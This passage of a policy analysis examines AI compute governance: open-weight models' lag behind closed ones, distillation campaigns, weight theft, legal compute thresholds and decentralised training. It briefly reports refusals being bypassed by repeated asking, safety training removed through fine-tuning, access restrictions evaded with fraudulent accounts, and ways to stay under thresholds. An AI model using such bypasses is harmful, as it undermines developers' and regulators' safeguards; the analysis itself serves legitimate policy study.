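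Defenders have used some of the time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities after Mythos arrived, and treats this as a sign that AI is finding flaws at scale. But ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack* notes that American developers give only a few hundred approved organisations access to their most capable cyber models, and nobody can know in advance which organisations attackers will choose. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, during an internal OpenAI test. Hugging Face defended itself partly with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI's name outside China), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

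After finding a flaw, defenders must also fix it and get the update to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, includes an October 2026 test of the newer GLM-5.3. The model studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. For six releases, it turned them into working exploits at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so a defender who found it first can lose that lead before users get the update.

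### How far open-weight models lag behind

When a developer releases a model's weights (its trained parameters), other people can use the model without the compute needed to train it. The time between the release of a closed frontier model and that of an equally capable open-weight one therefore roughly measures how long a lead in compute keeps a capability exclusive.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points.

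AISI estimates that open models lag behind closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding vulnerabilities. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

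AISI warns that these results do not predict whether open models will reproduce the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Its simulated networks have no active defenders, and its findings apply only to cyber capabilities. AISI did not tune the open models for best performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agrees that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated GLM-5.3's lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months.

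Other evidence suggests that these estimates of the lag may be too short. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, compared with private benchmarks that developers can't train for. But open models have become more useful in practice. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open reasoning model that drew wide attention in January 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding tasks as leading closed models.

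All these figures measure the time since the frontier passed the follower's current level, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* A government preparing for a new danger needs to know how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier, which could be longer or shorter.

The lag is also shorter than better algorithms alone would explain. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5, which scored 150 on the index in August 2025, was trained with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148 less than six months later with about a tenth of the training compute, 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, a developer with a fixed budget would need a full year to make up that difference. At 60× a year, it would need almost seven months. Growing budgets, copied methods, tuning to benchmarks, and training on the outputs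 of stronger models may explain some of the faster catch-up.

### The falling price of a fixed capability

The original GPT-4 scored 126 on Epoch AI's index in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored 146 with a fifth of GPT-4's training compute, and anyone can download it.

Running a model at a given level of capability has become cheaper too. AISI compared the prices of pairs of models on tasks that both models solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. The gap was smaller between Opus 4.6, which cost $15.17, and GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12. These are advertised prices, which may differ from the cost of the computing. A simulated network attack that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, so the price of compute does little to discourage a single attack.

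An open model also lacks most of the protections of a closed one. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model, but it can't do any of this to copies once the weights are public. Developers train many models to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that someone with the weights can often easily undo this training. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

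Removing refusals or adding a skill usually means fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples. By the training formula, fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens takes 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9), or about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. A server with eight H100s running at 30% of its top speed could finish in under four days. The run would use about one fifty-thousandth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, far below any threshold a government has proposed for frontier models.

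### Distillation

A company can also gain much of a closed model's ability without its weights by training a weaker model on its answers, a method called distillation. The written-out reasoning behind an answer is especially valuable, because the weaker model can learn the steps as well as the result.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that distillation lets a company match a broad range of a stronger model's abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Its evidence includes Olmo 3, which used distillation among other techniques and beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Savings can be much larger for a narrow skill such as mathematics. Small models lose a lot of ability, though. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on a mathematics competition test, while a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it solved 72.6%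 and a 1.5-billion-parameter one solved 28.9%. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in general use.

American developers reported large-scale distillation in 2026. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

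*Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (Infobae, 2026) describes a later Anthropic report that accused seven companies of secretly using Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. Alibaba's operators allegedly added a fixed instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering, then turned the results into training data for the company's Qwen models. Anthropic also said that Moonshot AI had secretly passed about 300,000 of its own customers' questions to Claude in ten days and shown the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its own model.

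In September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. China called the claims "unfounded accusations" and said that distillation is common across the industry, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. American developers may do it too. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a newspaper report that the American company Thinking Machines generated early training data with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and other models.

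The number of exchanges does not show how much the companies gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. The accusers are commercial or national rivals of the accused, and they have not published the account records that would let outsiders check their claims.

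Chip controls have little effect on distillation itself, but they can limit other stages of training. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls because extracting capabilities at scale takes advanced chips, but this is only partly convincing. Epoch AI guesses that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. Training a model with DeepSeek-R1's 37 billion active parameters on that many tokens would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or less than a day on 1,000 H100s. But a company distilling Claude first needs a good model to train further, and Epoch AI puts R1's total training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 200 times as much. The company probably also needs large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own trial and error.

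Developers can instead restrict access to their models' outputs. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that new safeguards had cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Anonymous sources in the same article said the Chinese companies then turned to OpenAI. On 30 September OpenAI reported disrupting a campaign that involved more than 15,000 users, and linked its core to Moonshot AI, which has denied developing its models through distillation. Companies can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, and these purchases are much harder to block. A developer could stop most distillation by keeping its best model to itself, but it would lose the income from selling access.

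Distillation needs a stronger model to copy. If a cap stops every developer from training a model with a dangerous capability, no one can distill that capability either, but an export control that leaves American developers free to train such a model doesn't prevent others from distilling it.

### Running, stealing and deleting a model

Training takes thousands of chips because the developer wants to process trillions of tokens within months. A single H100 running at 30% of its top speed would need about 4,000 years to train Llama 3.1 405B. A 1,000-token answer from the finished model takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP, assuming two operations per parameter for each token. That is roughly three seconds of computation for the same chip at the same speed. Training took as much computation as about 47 billion such answers.

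Running a model mainly requires enough memory to hold its parameters. At two bytes each, Llama's 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so eleven chips can hold them, or six if each parameter is stored in one byte. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

Running a model on a large scale still takes a lot of compute. One server can run a few copies, while a large data centre can run many more, and faster. Control of data centres can therefore limit activities that need thousands of copies at once, but it offers little protection where one copy is enough.

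The weights are also easy to carry. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett says the largest open models are about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A one-gigabit internet connection could transfer that in a little over two hours. Pilz and colleagues expect competitors, governments and perhaps major terrorist groups to try to steal the weights of highly capable models.

Barnett argues that if a government discovered that a model was dangerous and ordered the developer to delete it, nobody could yet verify the deletion. During training, many chips hold copies of the weights, and the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model. Inspectors could watch the known copies being erased, but they would also have to show that no others existed. Tamper-proof logs might help, but someone could still extract the weights by measuring physical signals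 from the hardware as it runs. The developer might want to keep a copy, and could take one more easily than an outsider could. Someone might also have copied the weights before the inspectors arrived.

Barnett, like Sastry and colleagues, therefore favours control during training. Containing a catastrophically dangerous model after training would mean monitoring every group of chips large enough to run it. Two eight-chip H100 servers would be enough to run a one-terabyte model.

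## Does training compute still show how capable or dangerous a model is?

A large training run is still a good reason to examine a model closely, but a small one no longer shows that the model is weak. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 far outscores the original GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, although its training took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of what GPT-4's took. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. That presumption covers a model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 but not the much stronger Kimi K2.5.

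### The thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the first training-compute threshold in October 2023, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI. The EU and several American states followed.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Report training plans, safety-test results and security measures to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
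| EU AI Act (June 2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 FLOP, if the compute also cost more than $100 million | Safety duties for developers | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 (September 2025) | 10^26 FLOP, with stricter duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish safety plans and reports on new models, report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
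| New York RAISE Act (December 2025) | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU's threshold is the lowest of those for general-purpose models, and the Commission has begun to enforce the duties attached to it. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from July 2026, delayed other parts of the AI Act but left these duties on schedule, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, some about safety testing and security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

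The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, through a "delegated act". LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had called for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the relevant part of the Act as amended in July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

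### The case for a threshold as a first filter

The Institute for Law & AI's article recommends using a threshold to decide which models to examine more closely. Training compute suits that purpose because developers know it early. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that companies plan large runs carefully and can calculate the total from the model's design and the amount of data. A law can therefore require strong security before training starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that without such a rule, governments tend to hear about a new model only when its developer announces it or chooses to tell them.

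In principle, an outsider can also check the figure. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so an outsider could use their records to estimate how much computation a customer bought. Because frontier training runs are so expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

Testing models for dangerous abilities would measure the risk more directly, but the Institute's article describes several problems with relying on tests alone. Testers can show that a model has an ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one. Different testers choose different tests and may reach different conclusions about the same model. A developer could train a model to do badly on a known test. The results also arrive after the developer has paid for the training, so the developer can't know in advance whether the law will apply. The article therefore recommends using training compute to decide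 which models to test, then judging those models by the results.

Any compute threshold will misclassify some models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks rise gradually, while a threshold divides models sharply into two groups. If the threshold only triggers tests, covering a harmless model by mistake wastes some time and money. Missing a dangerous one could do far more harm, which favours a low threshold, as long as the regulator has enough staff to handle every model above it.

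### Hooker's objections and the replies

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued against compute thresholds in 2024. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), she held that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, and that more compute does not always bring more risk. She also objected that thresholds ignore ways to improve a model's results after training.

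The comparison of Kimi K2.5 with GPT-4 supports her first point. However, compute can still work as a filter when some large models turn out to be weak, as long as small models are not unexpectedly strong. Zhang and colleagues found that the performance ceiling for a given amount of pre-training compute has held steady on most benchmarks, which gives some support for a limit on how capable small models can be. But Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with far less compute, so a threshold close to the frontier can miss models that are nearly as capable as the ones it covers.

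The usual reply to Hooker's second point is to leave a safety margin. The Institute's article cites estimates that improvements after pre-training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, can raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. If a regulator expected danger at 10^26 FLOP and allowed for the largest of these gains, it would set the threshold at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That threshold would cover Kimi K2.5, but also many models that pose no unusual danger.

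Thresholds also become outdated, and the two main trends call for opposite corrections. As algorithms improve, models need less compute to become equally dangerous, so a regulator who wants to keep catching them has to lower the threshold. But growing budgets also push more models over any fixed threshold, and a regulator who wants a manageable caseload has to raise it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly.

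Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how fast the number of frontier models regulators would have to oversee could grow. They assumed that the compute available for AI would increase about 4.1-fold a year. They allocated 40% of it in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, to training models that developers would release. They then divided that training compute between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

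| Threshold | Publicly available models above it, April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 (45–148) |

These figures count models worldwide, including some that European or American law would not cover. They also depend on continued growth in large training runs. Kumar and Manning's data set leaves out models that few people use or cite, so the true numbers could be higher.

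A threshold that moves with the largest training run would keep the number of models covered each year steadier. Kumar and Manning expect a median of 14 to 16 new models a year to be trained with compute within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. But once the largest run has grown tenfold, a new model that only matches the capabilities of the old frontier falls outside the rule, even though it is just as dangerous. A moving threshold is therefore more useful to a government that wants to keep track of the most advanced models than to one that wants to contain a particular capability.

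### Reinforcement learning and the count of training compute

For years, developers improved their models mainly by pre-training larger ones on more text. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, shifted part of the effort to reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model problems with checkable answers, lets it write out many attempts, and adjusts its parameters to make successful reasoning more likely. The trained model does similar reasoning when it answers a user, which raises the compute needed for inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's charts showing that o1's score on a mathematics competition rose with both the compute used for reinforcement learning and the compute used on each problem.

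The formula of six operations per parameter per token does not measure reinforcement learning well, because much of the compute goes to generating attempts, which takes only two operations per parameter per token. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens, which takes about 10^24 FLOP. The model then attempts a million problems 64 times each, at 10,000 tokens per attempt. Generating these attempts takes 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and training on all of them takes another 3.8 × 10^23. Reinforcement learning therefore adds about half as much compute as pre-training used, and a regulator who looked only at the model's size and pre-training data would miss it.

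The law can include this compute. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and the Institute's article quotes a passage from the Act that includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before release. SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, and the industry has no standard method of counting. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that the EU's threshold may miss the real source of a reasoning model's ability unless regulators interpret "cumulative" quite broadly. That seems too pessimistic about reinforcement learning, which happens before release and is plainly meant to improve the model. The criticism is fairer when the gain comes from inference after release.

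The shift also weakened the link between training compute and capability within a single company. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model that OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. It argued that OpenAI could gain more from extra post-training on a smaller model than from scaling up pre-training further. It expected OpenAI's later models to use more compute again as reinforcement learning grew, so GPT-5 may have been a temporary exception. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is above the EU's threshold but below the threshold of 10^26 in the American laws.

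### How far inference can lift a model

Extra inference can take two forms. A model can reason for longer in one attempt, or it can make many attempts in parallel and choose among them. Ord cites studies in which ten times more inference often helped as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. He suggests a rule of thumb, in which an "order of magnitude" is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

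A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) FLOP, or about 6 × 10^26. Ord rounds this to 10^27. The model's training compute would be below every threshold for general-purpose models in the table, but it would perform like a model well above them all.

The result is sensitive to the 0.7. The studies Ord cites imply values from 0.5 to 1, which would put the same model's effective compute anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP. The rule also assumes that the benefit continues across the whole range, whereas many methods reach a plateau. Parallel attempts are one example. If a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one correct answer, and 1,000 make one almost certain. But someone must be able to recognise the correct answer. If nobody can, and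 the model's most common answer is used instead, that answer may be wrong. Further attempts may also all fail if the model lacks a fact that the solution depends on.

Extra inference compute helps most with problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and with tasks that take many steps. It is therefore more worrying for cybersecurity, where an attacker can test whether an exploit works, than for biological weapons, where checking a design takes laboratory work.

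Developers have also been raising the plateaus. Ord points to OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much inference as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model, without its performance levelling off. He thinks OpenAI's "deep research" tool, built on o3, may already have outperformed a system pre-trained on 10^26 FLOP while technically below that threshold, though this is his judgement rather than a measurement. He also says an older model such as GPT-4 might not be able to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference, because developers first have to train a model to reason productively for that long.

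The compute needed to run a model is a weak barrier for a single task. The model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP for a 1,000-token answer. Ten thousand times that amount is 2 × 10^18 FLOP, which would take one H100 just under two hours at 30% of its top speed. A 100,000-fold increase, to 100 million tokens, would take a server with eight H100s less than two and a half hours. AISI's simulated network attack used that many tokens.

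A developer could deliberately stay below a compute threshold. Ansari's *Beyond Training* lists four ways to do this that other researchers have identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using more inference than would otherwise be economical. A rule that counts cumulative training compute can deal with some of the first three. Extra inference adds no training compute, and Ansari finds that neither the EU's Act nor the former American order addresses it.

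### Specialised models

Some models become highly capable in one field with very little training compute. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2020, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence. It was a major scientific advance, yet training it took less than 10^23 FLOP, under a hundredth of the EU's threshold. It would also have fallen below the lower threshold that Executive Order 14110 set for models trained on biological data.

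AlphaFold 2 is a research tool, but other specialised models are easier to misuse. The Institute's article describes MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules. Researchers reversed its goal so that it searched for toxic molecules. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, some predicted to be at least as deadly as known chemical agents. These were computer designs, and making the substances is a separate, difficult task.

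A lower threshold for each dangerous field would cover more of these models, but it would be hard to enforce because inspectors would have to find out how much of a model's data was biological, and the law would have to say how much is enough. A university could perform 10^23 FLOP in about six weeks with a hundred H100s running at 30% of their top speed. The EU's threshold applies only to general-purpose models. According to a German magazine article, *Neu: GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, the Commission's guidelines start from 10^23 FLOP when defining that category but exclude models that do only one job, such as forecasting the weather. A specialised biology model could therefore fall outside these rules however much compute its developer used.

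### Proposed repairs

#### Counting inference

One repair is to combine training and inference compute in a single score. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, propose a weighted sum of their logarithms:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

Ord's rule of thumb has the same form, with a = 1 and b = 0.7. With those weights, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would match one trained with 10^26 if its users increased inference compute about 700-fold.

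The main difficulty is choosing the weights. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues' own theory implies that the best way to use inference depends on how hard the task is and how capable the model is, so a single value of b would be too high for some tasks and too low for others. Ord also raises a legal problem. Including inference would change what thresholds identify, from dangerous models to dangerous uses of models. A previously unregulated model could then become regulated because one customer used more inference compute.

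Ord's alternative is to set a lower threshold for models that can make good use of extra inference. A law might cover every model above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, plus those above 10^24 whose post-training has taught them to reason at length. Regulators would then not need to monitor each use of a model. But leading models now normally have this reasoning ability, so in practice the second threshold would replace the first, and the law would cover many more models.

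Treaty proposals sometimes limit post-training separately. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would ban training runs above a compute threshold. The thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold disagreement about how much compute is too dangerous. The strictest proposal would also ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP. That would stop a developer from adding a large amount of reinforcement learning to an existing model, but it would still allow ordinary fine-tuning on a single server.

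*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes the most complete method of counting training compute. It counts every earlier computation that could have changed a model's output, including data preparation, training and the compute used by other AI models. A distilled model's total would therefore include the training compute of the stronger model it learned from, which would close a large gap in existing rules. But the records would be very hard to assemble. A company that secretly distilled a competitor's model would not report it, and the competitor might not publish its own training compute. Web text also now contains a lot of AI-generated writing, so regulators would have to decide how much influence from other models is too small to count.

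#### Testing capabilities and regulating use

A regulator could let test results override the compute figure. The EU's AI Act already allows this, because the Commission can decide that a model below 10^25 FLOP has equivalent capabilities or impact. It could use that power for Kimi K2.5. But the AI Office first has to notice such a model and find the staff to assess it. Caputo expects the compute threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives the office a definite list to start from. Finding capable models below the threshold will get harder if they come from many more companies. Britain has no statutory threshold that could become outdated, but AISI's pre-release tests depend on agreements that developers could withdraw from.

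Another option is to regulate inference, for example by checking who large customers are or watching for suspicious patterns of use. *Beyond Training* assesses 20 such measures and finds that commercial providers already use the technology behind 15 of them. However, Ansari rates none of the measures as adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into the model. Checking customers is also harder for inference than for training, because the provider handles huge numbers of small requests, often sent by software, instead of one large order. Reading those requests would intrude on users' privacy far more than recording the size of a training run.

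#### Rules for the developer

Some laws now set thresholds for the company as well as the model. SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and have yearly revenue above $500 million. The RAISE Act is similar, and Illinois's SB 315 also includes a revenue test. A developer that has passed the compute threshold once keeps its company-wide duties even if its next model takes less compute, as GPT-5 probably did.

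Rules of this kind suit organisation-wide duties, such as protecting model weights, reporting incidents and letting employees raise concerns. They also avoid disputes over whether a fine-tuned version counts as a new model. But adding a revenue test to a compute threshold makes a law cover fewer developers, so it does nothing about capable models below the threshold. SB 1047's $100 million cost test worked the same way. At early-2024 prices, 10^26 FLOP cost about $500 million, so the test would not have exempted any model above the compute threshold until prices had fallen fivefold.

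To cover more efficient models, a law would have to replace the compute threshold with the company test, for example by regulating every developer that spends more than a set amount on AI research. That would cover a rich company however it divided its compute between training, experiments and inference. It would still miss a small company with little revenue that releases an open-weight model, and anyone who modifies that model.

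### When running a model takes more compute

Heavy inference use makes training-compute thresholds less reliable, but it could make control over the total supply of compute more valuable. Ord points out that if a model needs 100 times more inference to reach a given level, the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks at that level. The first systems to match human workers might then cost more than the workers do, which would give governments some time to study them. Stolen or open-weight models would also be less useful to people without a data centre.

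The size of this effect depends on how often someone needs the capability. If every 1,000-token answer from the 100-billion-parameter model takes 10,000 times the usual inference compute, an eight-chip server can produce about 100 such answers a day. A million such answers would take 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the model's training compute. A limit on chips would therefore restrict people who need many such answers, but not a criminal who needs one working exploit.

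A limit of this kind has to apply to the hardware, because examining individual training runs would not reveal the activity. Two of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include bans on processing speeds above 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second, respectively. These speeds correspond to roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at full speed, and the bans would restrict inference as well as training. Yet Ord notes that inference is much easier than training to spread across many locations, so governments that watch only the largest data centres could miss it.

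The protection also weakens as inference gets cheaper. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost per unit of inference fell by 90% in 18 months. If the cost kept falling at that rate, a task that took 10,000 times the usual inference would cost the same in six years as an ordinary answer does today.

Developers can also use large amounts of inference compute to train a model that needs less of it. Google DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Before choosing each move, the program used its neural network thousands of times to search through possible moves. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the result of the search, so that it could make better choices without searching, and repeated the process with the improved network. If a similar method works for general-purpose models, a developer with a large data centre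 could run the inference once, train a smaller model on the results and release its weights. Anyone who downloaded that model would get much of the benefit without the data centre.

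## Can a frontier model be trained on scattered hardware?

Large companies already train frontier models across several data centres, but nobody has trained one by pooling many owners' hardware over the internet. At the end of 2025, the largest training runs on pooled hardware had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4. A government could still find a company's linked data centres because they are large and few, but it might not notice any of the sites in a pool of small machines.

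### Distributed and decentralised training

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two kinds of training that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites. In decentralised training, many contributors supply the hardware and no central body coordinates them. By these definitions, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is a distributed model, and INTELLECT-1, from the start-up Prime Intellect, is a decentralised one. xAI trained Grok 3 the traditional way, with one owner and one location. Other writers, including those at Epoch AI, use "decentralised" for both kinds.

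Companies turn to distributed training mainly because they need electricity. Kryś and colleagues cite projections that the largest training runs will draw five gigawatts or more by 2030, which is hard to supply at a single site. Decentralised projects aim to build models that their contributors own in common and that can compete with the largest companies' models. By mid-2025 the best-known start-ups in the field had raised a combined total of about $145 million.

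No project was fully decentralised by then. Most still relied on a central server to combine the results, or on an organisation to assign the work. In a true peer-to-peer network, the machines would do both jobs themselves, and training would continue if any one of them dropped out.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Developers usually divide a training run between sites by "data parallelism". Each site holds a complete copy of the model and processes its share of a batch, the group of examples that the model learns from before its parameters change. The site then computes a gradient, which contains one number for every parameter, giving the direction and size of the change that parameter needs. After every batch, the sites have to exchange their gradients and apply the average so that their copies stay identical.

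Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long this would take over a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 megabits per second (Mbps). The example is DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. With 32 bits for each number, sent once and received once, a single update takes

2 × (671 × 10^9) × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10^6 bits per second) ≈ 716,000 seconds

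or about eight days. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. The whole run would therefore take about 5,000 years. To finish each exchange within ten minutes, the developer would have to settle for a model of about 600 million parameters.

Data centres avoid the problem by having far more bandwidth. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, one rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips has network ports with a combined speed of 28.8 trillion bits per second. At that speed, the eight-day exchange would take about a second and a half.

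### How DiLoCo reduces communication

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, in 2023. It lets each site work alone for many steps before it contacts the others. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe the procedure:

1. All the sites start with the same parameters, θ.
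2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H ordinary steps. These are the "inner" steps.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. For site m, this gives a difference Δ_m, which contains the combined effect of all H steps.
4. The M sites pool their differences by averaging them: Δ = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. In the "outer" step, the system treats Δ as if it were a single gradient and uses it to update θ. Every site copies the result and starts the next round.

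The outer step uses momentum, which carries part of the previous rounds' direction into the new round. The DeepMind researchers found that this gave much better models than just averaging the sites' parameters.

Because the sites exchange data once every H steps, the total traffic falls by a factor of H. In the 2023 experiments, H went up to 500 with only a small loss in performance. For DeepSeek-V3, an H of 500 would mean about 470 exchanges instead of 235,000, and the 5,000 years would shrink to about eleven. That is still far too long, so developers also compress what they send.

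Quantisation uses fewer bits for each number a site sends. INTELLECT-1 used 8 bits instead of 32, and later experiments used 4. Sparsification sends only some of the changes, usually the largest. A site can record what it left out and add it to its next update, so small changes get through eventually.

Covenant AI combined these methods for Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, explain that the system divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Every change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position:

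64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits, instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits

This makes each update 146 times smaller. The same compression would cut the exchanges in the DeepSeek example from eleven years to about 27 days, assuming 500 inner steps per round. But Covenant AI used only 30, and at that rate the exchanges would take well over a year. Both figures are optimistic because they don't include the time each site in Covenant's system needs to download every other site's updates.

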